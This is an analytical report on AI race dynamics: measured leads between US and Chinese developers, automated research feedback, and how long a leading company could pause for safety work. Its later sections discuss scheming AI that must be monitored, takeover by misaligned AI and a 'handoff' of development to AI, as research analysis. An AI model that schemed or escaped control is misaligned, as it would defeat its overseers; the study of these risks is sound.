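All three figures may give the wrong idea of who was ahead. Anthropic announced another model, Claude Mythos Preview, in April 2026, but Epoch's index has no score for it. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that selected partners were using the model to find software flaws before its public release.

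The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) later tested Mythos Preview against GPT-5.5, the standard version of OpenAI's model. According to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), Mythos Preview scored 57 percent at turning software flaws into working attacks, compared with 41 percent for GPT-5.5. It also scored higher at fixing software problems (90 to 81 percent), but lower on a set of hacking puzzles (66 to 71 percent). At least part of Anthropic's apparent lag in April was therefore in the models it had released, not in those it had built.

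Comparing released models can understate or overstate a lead. Suppose the measured lead is four months. If the leader uses each new model in-house for three months before releasing it, while the follower releases its models immediately, the actual lead is seven months. If only the follower waits three months, the actual lead is one month. If both wait three months, the measured lead is correct.

Experts inside the companies know about unreleased models, but they may have reasons to exaggerate or play down their position. The Chinese company Z.ai placed the coding ability of its GLM-5.2 between that of two Anthropic models that were one and two months old. CAISI found GLM-5.2 significantly weaker than an older Anthropic model on a software test that the developers couldn't have seen. But Tang Jie, Z.ai's co-founder and chief scientist, has said that the gap between American and Chinese AI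 may be widening. Outside experts have less reason to slant their answers, but they don't know as much about what companies keep in-house.

### How close the leading companies are

Epoch's scores for each developer's best model at the start of August 2026 give the following distances:

| Developer | Best model on the index | Score | Months behind at 15 points a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Anthropic** | Claude Fable 5 | 162.5 | – |
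| **OpenAI** | GPT-5.5 Pro | 161.7 | 0.6 |
| **Moonshot (China)** | Kimi K3 | 157.3 | 4.1 |
| **Alibaba (China)** | Qwen 3.8 Max | 156.4 | 4.8 |
| **Google** | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 154.6 | 6.3 |
| **Meta** | Muse Spark 1.1 | 154.3 | 6.5 |
| **xAI** | Grok 4.5 | 153.9 | 6.9 |

Anthropic's lead over OpenAI was too small to be certain. Epoch AI's 90 percent range for Claude Fable 5 is 159.3 to 165.8, a width equal to about five months of progress. The order of two models can also change when Epoch updates its data. Gemini 3.1 Pro was 2.4 points above OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro in the scores Epoch published in May, but it is half a point below in the later scores.

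Individual models don't lead for long. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that GPT-4 led the index for about a year after its release in 2023. Another model overtook it in February 2024. Since then the lead has changed hands 17 times, and the median lead has lasted about seven weeks.

But many of these changes were between models from the same company. In Epoch's data, OpenAI held the top score for all but about six weeks of the 21 months from September 2024 to June 2026, usually by replacing its own best model. Arbel and Tokson cite the constant reshuffling of leaderboards as a sign that AI is becoming a commodity, but the company at the top changed far less often than the model did. However, its lead was often only two or three points.

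### How far behind open and Chinese models are

Most of the leading open models are Chinese, so measuring how far open models lag behind closed ones is nearly the same as measuring how far China lags behind the United States. Epoch found that open models were four months behind on average between January and May 2026, compared with its earlier finding of three months for 2023 to October 2025.

The four-month estimate is generous to open models. Epoch repeatedly resampled its benchmark results and counted an open model as having caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5 percent of the samples, so a model can pass this test while probably still being worse. If the open model must have the higher score, the lag is six months. The average gap was 8 points, which is 6.4 months at 15 points a year.

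Public benchmarks may also make open models look better than they are, because developers can tune their models to do well on them. *How far behind are open models*, a comparison of public and private tests on the forum LessWrong, found that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. On benchmarks that the Chinese developer DeepSeek chose, for example, its V4 Pro model was about as good as American models released two months earlier. CAISI evaluated the same model on tests it picked in advance, including some that weren't public, and found a lag of eight months. DeepSeek's and CAISI's results largely agreed on a well-known set of science questions, where V4 Pro scored 90 percent and Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 91. On CAISI's private programming test, V4 Pro scored 44 percent and Opus 4.6 scored 60.

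*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 study from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), measures how well models carry out cyberattacks. AISI gave the models 70 short tasks that each tested one skill, such as finding a flaw in a website. It also had them attack a simulated company network in 32 steps, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 was four months behind the frontier on the short tasks and almost seven months behind on the long attack. AISI considers the second result weaker evidence because it had fewer simulated networks than short tasks.

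| Model | Test | Months behind |
|---|---|---|
| **DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026** | DeepSeek's choice of benchmarks | 2 |
| | CAISI, all subjects | 8 |
| **GLM-5.2, June 2026** | CAISI, all subjects | 6 |
| | CAISI, cyber | 4 |
| | AISI, cyber | 4–7 |
| **Kimi K3, July 2026** | Epoch AI's index | 4 |

These figures fit the longer record. Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months.

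It is less clear whether the lag is shrinking. AISI's newer result is shorter than the 6 to 10 months it measured for open models released in the first nine months of 2025. But AISI warned that open models might not repeat the large jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April. An October entry in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the best open model, GLM-5.3, 6 to 7 months behind in cyber capabilities, which doesn't suggest that the lag has kept shrinking.

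News reports have been more dramatic. When Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that it had beaten the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI in a test of front-end coding (building the visible part of a website or app). A week later, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* found that it was well behind the best models at cyberattacks. In AISI's simulated attack, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the best American models reached 28.5. In 41 attempts to exploit flaws in a web browser's code, it never gained full control, whereas the best models did so in about 20.

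Stanford University's 2026 AI Index declared the gap between the US and China "effectively closed" because the best American model led by only 2.7 percent in March, according to Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero* (2026). A lead that small can still be several months of progress. On Epoch's index, 2.7 percent of a score of 160 is 4.3 points, or about three and a half months. This is only an illustration, because Stanford's figure doesn't come from that index.

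### How knowledge reaches followers

In 2025, Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). Followers with so much less compute would probably fall further behind if they had to discover everything themselves.

**Publication** gives followers some discoveries they didn't have to make themselves. Google published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017, and OpenAI then used it to overtake Google, as Arbel and Tokson recall. But leaders also read what followers publish. Meta reportedly set up teams to work out how DeepSeek had built its R1 model. Publication therefore brings competitors closer together without necessarily favoring the one that is behind. Published methods also take time to use. If training a new model takes three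 months, a follower that learns a method today is at least three months from having a model that uses it.

**Independent rediscovery** becomes easier once a rival has shown that something is possible. OpenAI revealed little about how it built o1, its first model trained to reason at length before answering. Four months after o1's first release in September 2024, DeepSeek released R1, which could do the same. R1 scored higher on Epoch's index than the first version of o1, but by then OpenAI had a newer version that scored 3 points higher still. In biology, a small academic team came close to reproducing Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, within seven months.

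**Staff moves** spread knowledge that companies never publish, such as which experiments failed. Epoch gives the example of researchers moving from OpenAI to Mistral AI, a French company with less compute. Researchers also move to developers with more compute. Junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn around $350,000 a year, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek, and most Chinese researchers who go to American institutions stay there. Staff moves probably shorten leads among American companies more than they help China catch up, although nobody seems to have measured the effect in months.

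The evidence for **distillation** is better. Anthropic says DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. Epoch estimates that MiniMax alone may have obtained 100 billion tokens (fragments of text) from Claude. About 4 billion tokens were enough to transfer much of R1's reasoning ability to smaller models. On a mathematics competition where R1 scored 80 percent, a model with 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) scored 73 percent, and one with 1.5 billion scored 29 percent.

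Epoch guesses that distillation lets a follower get close to a leader's abilities with several times less compute. If it cut the compute needed to a third, a tenfold compute disadvantage would shrink to about threefold. But a model trained this way may do well on familiar benchmarks and worse elsewhere. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests this as a possible reason for Kimi K3's weak results in cyberattacks. Followers also need additional compute for their models to learn by trial and error.

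**Theft of model weights**, the full set of a model's parameters, would shorten a lead more than any other single event. A thief who copied the weights would have the leader's model that same day, but would need enough chips to run it and would still lack the methods for building the next one. Arbel and Tokson argue that AI companies are easier targets than government nuclear facilities. They cite one known breach, in which someone stole proprietary data from a major AI company, and the possibility that others went unnoticed. This evidence is enough to take the danger seriously, but it doesn't show how much theft has shortened leads so far.

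A company can block distillation by keeping its best model in-house, but it then gives up the revenue from selling it. Rivals would also have less reason to look for a method if they didn't know that it worked. They could still learn about it through theft or from staff who change companies. Arbel and Tokson's claim that racing ahead helps competitors therefore applies best to a company that releases its models quickly.

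Epoch concludes that these channels probably can't make up for a tenfold shortage of compute. It attributes the fairly steady lag mostly to a compute gap that hasn't changed much. The steady lag supports part of the case against the race, since American companies haven't increased their lead. But their followers haven't caught up either, and Epoch thinks the lag is unlikely to shrink much in the next two or three years, because American companies are building enormous data centers and export controls limit China's supply of chips. Leaders can also run more copies of the best AI to speed up their own research, which could lengthen the lag even if the compute gap stayed the same.

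### Comparison with AI 2027

In AI 2027, a scenario that AI Futures Project published in 2025, the leading company's competitors are 3 to 9 months behind it. Google, Meta, xAI and the best Chinese developers were within this range in August 2026, judging by their released models. OpenAI was less than a month behind Anthropic.

The nearest competitor matters most to a company thinking about slowing down, because that competitor would overtake it first. The range in AI 2027 is about right for the leader's lead over most of the field, but probably too long for its lead over the nearest competitor. It could still be accurate if the leader's in-house model were much better than that competitor's, which outsiders can't check.

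The scenario also has one company stay ahead for years, which resembles OpenAI's position between late 2024 and mid-2026 more than it resembles the near tie that followed. The lead isn't secure, though, because Chinese spies steal the company's model weights in early 2027.

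## What automated AI research does to a lead

Once AI systems do AI research, a leader staying three months ahead could finish with a far larger advantage in ability than it started with, because progress would be faster. In Gan's model, the last three months of the takeoff period bring slightly more progress than the first 15. It is less clear whether automated research would also lengthen the lead, or keep followers from ever catching up.

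### How AI speeds up its own development

Once a model can do AI research, a company can run thousands of copies of it at once. The copies discover better training methods, which the company uses to train a better model. Copies of that model then do the next round of research faster. This could lead to a rapid rise in ability, which researchers call an *intelligence explosion*.

An explosion isn't certain, because discoveries get harder as researchers use up the easy ones. Suppose AI does all the research, and doubling its research ability for the first time takes six months. If each doubling takes 1.5 times as much work as the last, the improved AI finishes the second in 4.5 months and the third in 3.4. If each takes three times as much work, the second takes nine months and the third 13.5. Progress speeds up only if each doubling takes less than twice the work of the one before.

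A shortage of compute for experiments can also hold research back. If experiments take up a fifth of a project's time and AI does everything else instantly, the project goes five times as fast. More or smarter AI researchers can't speed it up further unless they get more chips or find experiments that need less compute.

### Why the gap can grow while the lead stays the same

Gan's equations give a leader's capability *F* after *t* months at full speed:

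1 − 10^(−*F*) = 0.492 × (2^(*t*/12) − 1)

Suppose a follower repeats this path exactly three months later:

| Months since the leader began | Leader | Follower | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| **3** | 0.04 | 0.00 | 0.04 |
| **9** | 0.18 | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| **12** | 0.29 | 0.18 | 0.12 |
| **15** | 0.49 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| **18** | 1.00 | 0.49 | 0.51 |

The follower is always three months behind, but the gap grows about twelvefold. Part of this growth comes from the chips both companies keep adding. If AI didn't speed up research and the takeoff period still lasted 18 months, the gap would grow only from 0.10 to 0.25.

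If the leader's findings reached the follower fast enough to keep it only one month behind, the gap at the end would be 0.25 instead of 0.51. That is still large, because the leader makes as much progress in its last month as in its first 11. A one-month delay in copying discoveries therefore puts the follower much further behind late in the takeoff period than early on, unless the follower's own AI also speeds up its copying.

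A ceiling on progress would make the gap temporary. Suppose AI can't improve beyond the level that the leader reaches after 18 months. The follower three months behind would then narrow the gap to 0.40 after one month and 0.25 after two, and close it after three. The leader's large advantage would matter only if the leader could use it to do something lasting in those three months.

Whether a gap grows also depends on how we measure ability. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (2025) argues that models trained on small budgets will come close to much more expensive ones, because extra compute will add little ability. Part of the argument relies on training loss, which measures how badly a model predicts its training data. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) builds on this work and finds that the gap shrinks on a similar measure of loss, but that the most expensive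 models extend their lead forever on other measures.

The gap between two models can shrink on simple steps while growing on whole projects. Suppose the leader's model gets 10 percent of simple steps wrong and the follower's gets 20 percent wrong, and these rates later fall to 1 and 2 percent. The difference in error rates shrinks from 10 percentage points to 1. But if a project has 50 steps and a single mistake ruins it, both models at first complete less than 1 percent of such projects. Later the leader's model completes 61 percent and the follower's 36 percent. Research projects have many steps, so the completion rate is probably more relevant to automated research, although a researcher can often find and correct a mistake.

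### What could add months to the lead

Compute has a large effect on whether the lead itself grows. The follower in the example has 71 percent of the leader's compute on any given date, because its supply of chips also runs three months late. The same equations show what happens if a follower starts three months late with more or less compute than that, puts the same share into research and learns nothing from the leader:

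| Follower's compute, relative to the leader's | How long after the leader it finishes | Gap when the leader finishes |
|---|---|---|
| **100%** | 1.1 months | 0.29 |
| **71%** | 3.0 months | 0.51 |
| **50%** | 5.0 months | 0.63 |
| **10%** | 15.6 months | 0.87 |

With equal compute, the lead shrinks from three months to about one, because the follower goes through the early stages with more chips than the leader had at the same stages. The gap in ability still grows, from 0.04 to 0.29, so a growing gap doesn't mean that a follower is falling further behind in time.

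With half the leader's compute, the follower falls further behind in months as well. Revenue could therefore matter a lot, because a company with a better model may attract more customers, spend the money on chips and pull further ahead of its rivals. The compute gap in the last row is realistic for some competitors, since Epoch AI found a gap of more than ten to one between Anthropic and two Chinese developers. But the row exaggerates how far they would fall behind, because real followers learn from leaders.

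The leader's additional AI labor helps it pull ahead only if rivals can't use the same AI. In the examples so far, each company does research with its own models. Suppose instead that the follower has as much compute as the leader and can use the leader's newest model for its research. Both companies then progress at the same speed, and the gap stays at 0.04. At the pace of the last days of the takeoff period, a gap of 0.04 is a lead of about four days.

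Whitfill makes the related argument on the Effective Altruism Forum that a fast follower could overtake the leader by using the leader's own models. If OpenAI used GPT-6 to build GPT-7, and GPT-7 to build GPT-8, a follower could use GPT-8 to build GPT-9. Self-improving AI would then not secure the leader's position, contrary to what Amodei has suggested about America's lead over China. A leader could respond by keeping its best models in-house or limiting how much outsiders can use them.

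The follower Whitfill describes would have a hard time overtaking a leader that uses GPT-8 in its own research before selling it. By the time the follower got access, the leader might already have GPT-9. But holding models back costs the leader revenue that could buy chips, so it has to choose between using its models first and buying more chips, both of which are supposed to lengthen its lead.

A company whose AI finds better training methods can keep them secret from competitors, but software is much easier to copy than a data center. *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, by the research organization Forethought, says software advances would probably leak to covert projects. Besides better security, the defenses it suggests include choosing algorithms that work only with a lot of compute and designing software and chips together so that the software runs badly on other hardware. Both measures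 would make stolen software less useful to a small project, but they wouldn't do much against a rival with a comparable supply of chips.

### Explosions driven by software alone

The competition could look different if AI improved hardware as well as software. In *Three types of intelligence explosion*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) distinguish a software explosion, in which AI improves only AI software, from two broader types: one in which it also improves chip technology, and a "full-stack" explosion that includes chip production as well. They expect a software explosion to concentrate power in one country or company, and a full-stack explosion to spread it across many countries and industries.

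A company can improve its software in secret with chips it already owns, without waiting for new factories. To expand chip production, it needs machines, materials and electricity from many other companies, which would gain bargaining power and time to react. Davidson and colleagues point out that the feedback could continue through hardware if software progress never explodes or soon plateaus. It might start more gradually and still become very fast. A software leader could then lose its lead to a country with more industrial capacity.

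Forethought argues that a software explosion would be faster if hardware accumulated first. Its article criticizes Plan A, AI Futures Project's proposal for a US–China deal that would pause software progress in about 2030 while both countries kept building data centers. The world would have about 100 times as much compute in 2033 as in 2030, and about 10,000 times as much by 2040. AI Futures Project estimates that ten times more compute makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster. If the deal collapsed, an explosion that would have taken a year in 2030 would therefore take about two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040.

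Forethought calls this accumulated potential "dry tinder". Algorithms would add to it. Companies could keep researching them during the pause but would have to publish them, and an international body would forbid the dangerous ones. A company or country that broke the deal could then start using all the forbidden algorithms at once.

More projects would also be able to start an intelligence explosion, because more companies and countries would have the compute and know the methods. If a secret project could reach superintelligence within a week, each project would have a reason to go first out of fear that another might. Plan A tries to prevent this by placing each country's data centers where the other could destroy them. Forethought doubts that governments would detect cheating within days and then carry out the threat. If China attacked because an American project cheated, China would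 lose its own data centers too, and the American project might already have copied its models and algorithms to safety.

The size of this effect depends on how much compute speeds up research, and nobody has measured that for research done entirely by AI. Gan assumes that ten times more compute makes research only about three times faster. Under that assumption, the year-long explosion would still take more than a month in 2033. Forethought also notes that the accumulated chips matter little to someone who already considers an explosion 99 percent likely to cause extinction, but a great deal to someone who thinks a shortage of compute would otherwise prevent an explosion.

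A race without a deal would accumulate less of this potential, since developers would use new chips and algorithms as soon as they had them. But a latecomer would still benefit from starting with more hardware. In Gan's model, a company that has the same compute as the leader on any given date, but begins the takeoff period a year later, finishes it in 11 months, compared with the leader's 18. It arrives about five months after the leader, and its own period of danger is more compressed.

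### When a temporary lead becomes a lasting one

A lead could also become permanent through ordinary economic growth, even if AI research never explodes. Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a report for RAND, models two economies, a leader and a follower, in which AI can do all the work that people do. The model tracks the gaps between them in four areas:

- technology, or how good their AI is
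- deployment, or how much of their economy uses it
- hardware, or how much AI they can run
- other capital, such as buildings and machines

Copying and investment by the follower tend to shrink the gaps, but three kinds of feedback work against this. Better AI makes further AI research faster. Wider use of AI generates experience that improves the technology, which in turn leads to wider use. A richer economy can buy more hardware, so it can use more AI and gain more experience with it. If these effects widen the gaps so much that no feasible policy of the follower can restore the balance in time, the leader has what Sytsma calls a *decisive economic advantage*.

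If a technology lead speeds up research enough to outweigh copying, the lead grows by itself and the economies always diverge. Without that feedback, the outcome depends on how the other effects compare with the forces that close the gaps. Suppose the technology and deployment gaps would each shrink by about 20 percent a year if nothing sustained them. Let *β* be how strongly deployment improves technology, and *ρ* how strongly technology increases deployment.

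If *β* and *ρ* are both 0.1, a technology gap of 1 can sustain a deployment gap of 0.1 ÷ 0.2 = 0.5. That deployment gap can in turn sustain a technology gap of only 0.25, so the lead fades. If both are 0.3, a technology gap of 1 sustains a deployment gap of 1.5, which sustains a technology gap of 2.25, and the lead keeps growing. In general, with *d* for the rate at which each gap shrinks, this "flywheel" produces a lasting lead when

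*β* × *ρ* > *d*²

A shortage of hardware breaks the flywheel, because the leader can't use more AI than it has chips to run. The lead then lasts only if extra income buys enough hardware. If *μ* is the strength of that effect and hardware gaps also shrink at the rate *d*, the condition is

*β* × *μ* > *d* × (*d* − *μ*)

Sytsma's own scenarios show how the two conditions can give different answers:

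| Scenario | *d* | *β*, *ρ*, *μ* | Does the lead grow with plenty of hardware? | Does it grow when hardware is scarce? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Scaling wall** | 0.25 | 0.05, 0.1, 0.01 | No (0.005 < 0.063) | No (0.0005 < 0.06) |
| **Stable gap** | 0.15 | 0.2, 0.4, 0.05 | Yes (0.08 > 0.023) | No (0.010 < 0.015) |
| **Flywheel** | 0.20 | 0.9, 0.9, 0.1 | Yes (0.81 > 0.04) | Yes (0.09 > 0.02) |

A shortage of chips can help either the leader or the follower. In the middle scenario, it caps a lead that would otherwise grow without limit. In the last scenario, it protects the lead, because the leader earns and invests so much that the follower can't afford to catch up.

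Sytsma then ran 4,000 simulations with randomly chosen values for these and other quantities. The leader had a head start of 3 to 24 months. In about 21 percent of the simulations, the gaps tended to close. In another 28 percent they tended to widen, but on average the leader was only about 30 percent richer after 20 years. In the remaining 51 percent, the leader became at least 100 times as rich as the follower within 20 years.

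A longer head start had little effect on whether the economies diverged, but it made extreme outcomes more common. When investment responded quickly, the share of simulations with a hundredfold income gap rose from 46 percent with a three-month head start to 62 percent with a two-year one.

The 51 percent depends on the ranges from which Sytsma drew the values, so it shouldn't be read as a probability. In roughly five out of eight simulations, those ranges imply that a technology lead reinforces itself. Nearly four-fifths of these simulations ended in a hundredfold income gap, compared with only about 5 percent (82) of those without that feedback. Almost all of those 82 came from reinvestment in hardware, and only two from the flywheel. The model therefore supports the claim that automated research could make a lead last, but it provides little evidence about whether research will be strong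 enough to do so.

The assumption about copying is especially important. Sytsma bases the strongest feedback on Eth and Davidson's estimates that software progress is currently equivalent to doubling compute every six months, and that automated research could make it several times faster. Sytsma uses a fourfold speedup and assumes that half of software progress matters for the wider economy and that a quarter of the speedup stays with the leader after rivals have copied what they can. This gives a feedback of about 0.5 a year, at which a technology gap would double by itself in less than a year and a half. If only a twentieth of the speedup stayed with the leader, the feedback would be 0.1 and the doubling would take about seven years.

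Even an explosion wouldn't make the leader dominant immediately in this model. In a newsletter summary, also called *Decisive Economic Advantage*, the median time to a hundredfold income gap is about 10 years with a self-feeding technology lead and 14.5 years without one, though some simulations reached it in only three years. Followers could use this time to resist. Sytsma tested strong measures that slow the leader's research and its access to hardware, starting when the leader is five times as rich. These measures prevented the hundredfold gap in 93 percent of cases without self-feeding research, but in only 12 percent with it.

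The model leaves out several things that could limit or end a lead. It has no ceiling on technology, and it assumes that copying doesn't intensify as the gap grows. Sytsma acknowledges that if copying did intensify, the gap might settle at a very large but finite size. The model also leaves out loss of control, which could ruin the leader along with everyone else. Wealth also isn't the same as power over other countries, and Sytsma leaves open whether economic superiority would bring military superiority.

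### Signs of the feedback in 2026

AI already does some of the work of AI research, mainly by writing code. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch*, a 2026 commentary, treats coding agents (AI systems that program on their own) as the tools that are speeding up AI research. Anthropic had a strong lead in coding agents with Claude Code. If better research tools quickly produced a longer lead, Anthropic should have pulled away from OpenAI.

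OpenAI caught up with Anthropic within a few months. According to Second Thoughts, many people considered GPT-5.5 as good as Anthropic's Opus 4.7, and many insiders were going back to OpenAI's tools for coding and research. This is one observer's impression and covers only released products. Anthropic used Claude Code in-house but also sold it to competitors' programmers, so the episode also fits the argument that AI labor doesn't lengthen a lead if rivals can buy it. It is weaker evidence about a company that keeps its best research model to itself.

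Capability scores don't show a clear acceleration from automated research either. Epoch AI's latest estimate of the growth rate of the top score on its index is no higher than its earlier estimate. But if discoveries are getting harder, AI may be doing a growing share of the work just to keep the pace steady. Progress inside the companies could also be faster than the index shows.

Figures on how much of the work AI does can overstate how much it speeds up a project. If AI does 80 percent of the work instantly, but checking it doubles the time people need for the rest, the project goes two and a half times as fast instead of five. A company may also count writing code as most of the work when experiments take up most of the time. Outsiders usually have to rely on the company's own account of how long checking takes and how the project's time is divided.

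A more direct sign would be faster software progress without a matching increase in compute. Sytsma describes a scenario from Eth and Davidson in which progress equivalent to a doubling of compute would take one or two months instead of six. If the leader were also pulling ahead in months, followers would take longer and longer to match its results. The lag of open models has been fairly steady so far and shows no such increase, although distillation could be hiding part of the effect.

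The hardware feedback in Sytsma's model also looks weak for now. In late 2025, the world was spending about $410 billion a year on cloud infrastructure, or 0.4 percent of world output. In the example where gaps shrink by 20 percent a year, an economy would have to put more than 3 percent of its output into AI hardware to sustain a lead through this feedback, even with the strongest learning effect Sytsma considers. That threshold is far above recent spending, but well below the 10 percent Sytsma uses for a wartime mobilization.

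## How much of its lead a leader would spend on safety

A race without binding rules might turn out fairly well if the leading company happened to be careful, because it could pause for safety work and still finish first. That depends on how much a few months of work can improve safety and how many months of its lead a company would actually give up.

### Five levels of effort

*Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) compares five levels of effort to prevent misaligned AI from taking over. Greenblatt is the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization.

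| Plan | Who is willing to act | Time for safety work |
|---|---|---|
| **A** | Governments, under a strong international agreement | About 10 years |
| **B** | The US government | 1 to 3 years |
| **C** | The leading company | 2 to 9 months |
| **D** | A small team inside the company | Almost none |
| **E** | Almost nobody | None |

Plans C, D and E could all happen in a race where nobody chooses a policy. Greenblatt puts the risk of a takeover at 7 percent under Plan A and 75 percent under Plan E. *The current bottleneck is political will not research* gives his estimate for Plan D as about 45 percent and describes that plan as roughly today's world, with perhaps ten people in each company trying to put safety measures in place.

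These are one researcher's tentative guesses, but if they are roughly right, moving from Plan E to Plan D lowers the risk by 30 percentage points and needs only a small team. Moving from D to A lowers it by another 38 points and needs an international agreement. This helps explain why Greenblatt wants most effort to go into Plans C and D, where a company's own staff and leaders matter most.

*AI 2040*, a scenario by the AI Futures Project, labels its plans with similar letters. It recommends the US–China deal described in the previous section as Plan A, and calls its Plan C "Burn the Lead". thezvi's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* summarizes the alternatives and describes Plan D as the path the world is mostly still on.

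### A roadmap for a careful leader

A draft roadmap that supplements *AI 2040* works out what a company should do under Plan C. It assumes rivals would overtake the company within 1 to 12 months. The company's leaders would make large sacrifices for safety, such as slowing down for several months, but they would also be inclined to go ahead despite a large risk.

At first the company keeps improving its AI and preparing for the next phase, which begins when AI makes research staff about three times as productive. From then on, AI can do useful safety research, but it may also be *scheming* (pretending to cooperate while pursuing its own aims). The company therefore monitors its AI closely while getting as much safety work out of it as possible.

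The pause begins when the AI is capable enough to take over both AI research and safety research. The company uses the pause to test whether the AI can be trusted with this work and to fix any problems it finds. Afterwards, the company lets the AI manage the development of its own successors, a step called the *handoff*.

If the company paused much earlier, its AI would be less help with safety research. If it paused much later, the AI would be more dangerous, and its extra ability might not speed up the research. People would still have to understand the results before relying on them, so the AI would spend much of its time waiting.

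The company should spend most, but not all, of its lead on the pause, because after the handoff its AI has to make each new generation safe while rivals are still racing. If the safety methods barely slow development, the company can give them to its rivals. But rivals that are racing hard won't use methods that slow them down, so in that case the company's AI needs enough time to stay ahead or find a way to stop them. If the company used up its whole lead before the handoff, its AI would have to either neglect safety or lose the race.

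A company with an unusually long lead is an exception to this timing, because it has enough time to pause earlier as well. So is a company with poor security, if its rivals advance mainly by stealing its models and methods. Those rivals slow down when the leader does, so the leader loses almost none of its lead by pausing early.

The roadmap describes a takeover by misaligned AI as arguably the most likely outcome even if a company follows the plan, because a few months are too short to rule it out. It also predicts that real companies will act much less reasonably, probably scaling up too quickly and then putting off a deliberate handoff because they want to keep people involved. AI would then end up in charge anyway once people could no longer follow its work.

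A careful leader could also stop and let its rivals pass, then put everything it has into safety research and offer the results to whoever finishes first. Giving up the lead would show governments and competitors that the company takes the danger seriously, which is hard to show with a public warning. The AI safety researcher Joshua Clymer includes this option in his plan for a careful company.

Rivals might fail to use the research properly, although the roadmap acknowledges that a company could find this objection suspiciously convenient. It says a chief executive would be very unlikely to agree to be overtaken.

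### What a four-month pause could buy

Suppose a company with a six-month lead pauses for four months to work on safety, leaving it two months ahead. If AI makes safety work five times as fast, the company can do as much during the pause as it would ordinarily do in 20 months.

This assumes that AI speeds up every step, but checking and experiments can hold safety work back just as they hold back other AI research. If a quarter of the work can't go any faster, a project that used to take 20 months takes 5 months for that quarter and 3 months for the rest. The company then works only 2.5 times as fast:

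| Share of the work that AI can't speed up | Work done in four months if AI does the rest five times as fast | Work done if AI does the rest instantly |
|---|---|---|
| **None** | 20 months | No limit |
| **A quarter** | 10 months | 16 months |
| **Half** | 6.7 months | 8 months |

A single slow step can be a stricter limit than the averages suggest. If the company wants to observe a system's behavior for six months, the pause is too short.

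The case for pausing late depends on this speedup. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models one company with the same 18-month takeoff period and 75 percent risk as in his model of a race. His equations let us compare pauses at different times. In each case below, the company spends four months using all its compute for safety research, then continues along its full-speed path:

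| Start of the pause | Speed of safety work during the pause | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| **No pause** | – | 75% |
| **Beginning of the takeoff period** | Normal | 42% |
| **Halfway up the capability scale** | Normal | 59% |
| | 1.7 times normal | 49% |
| | 2.5 times normal | 41% |
| | 5 times normal | 33% |

If safety work goes at normal speed, pausing early is much better, because whatever the company learns protects it through the whole takeoff period. Pausing late is better only if AI makes safety work at least about 2.4 times as fast. A fivefold speedup is well above that, but if AI can't speed up a quarter of the work, the two pauses are almost equally good, and if it can't speed up half, pausing early is clearly better.

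In Gan's calculation, even a perfect late pause leaves a 29 percent chance of catastrophe, because a quarter of the danger falls in the first half of the capability scale. The roadmap assumes that a company can keep its AI under control fairly well until the pause. If that is right, waiting is less dangerous than in this calculation.

All of the figures also depend on the assumption that Gan's model of a race makes about how productive safety research is. The model behind these figures contains only one company, so it leaves out the danger from rivals that keep going.

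A stricter standard would need a longer pause. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) asks how a company could keep its hazard near 1 percent a month while finishing no more than a year late. The company would have to halve the final model's hazard nearly six times. Each halving takes 2.9 months if all its compute goes to safety research, so a four-month pause provides only 1.4 halvings. Safety research during development provides more, but if the company learns first and then develops at the usual speed, the shortest sufficient pause Gan finds is still 7.5 months.

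This policy benefits from the growth of compute. A company that starts a year late has four times as many chips, so it can follow the original path with an eighth of its compute instead of half. It can use some of the rest for safety research and still serve customers.

According to AI Futures Project, the leading country is four to eight months ahead. If its rival actually needed a year to catch up, the leader could pause for 7.5 months and still be ahead. A company whose nearest competitor is only weeks behind could not pause that long without losing its lead.

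### Safety work that leaves the lead intact

A leader can also do more safety research without slowing down, by taking compute from its customers. If Gan's baseline company raises its safety share from 5 to 14.8 percent this way, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 58 percent, and every new capability still arrives on its original date.

Timing matters here too. If the company starts with more than a third of its compute in safety research and reduces the share to 5 percent by the middle of the capability scale, the risk falls to 51 percent, while customers lose the same total amount of service, equal to about two months of what they would have received during the takeoff period. Customers lose less when compute is diverted early because the company has fewer chips and weaker models to offer them at that stage.

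Taking compute from capability research instead would use up part of the lead. In the baseline, each percentage point taken uses up about 0.11 months of the lead at first, but the delay also gives safety researchers more time.

Gan finds that the compute should usually come from customers' share if customers can use everything that capability research releases at the end. This changes once research takes up more than 64 percent of the company's compute, because customers then have so little left that a further cut hurts them a lot, while research has plenty to spare.

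Anthropic may already have passed this point. Its accounts imply that at least 73 percent of its compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to uses other than serving paying customers. Gan concludes that extra safety work at the company should come out of capability research. But the 73 percent includes free users and internal use, so the share for research could be below 64 percent.

Gan also takes the growth of compute as given. A real company that served fewer customers would earn less and might be able to buy fewer chips later, so even this kind of safety work could eventually shorten its lead.

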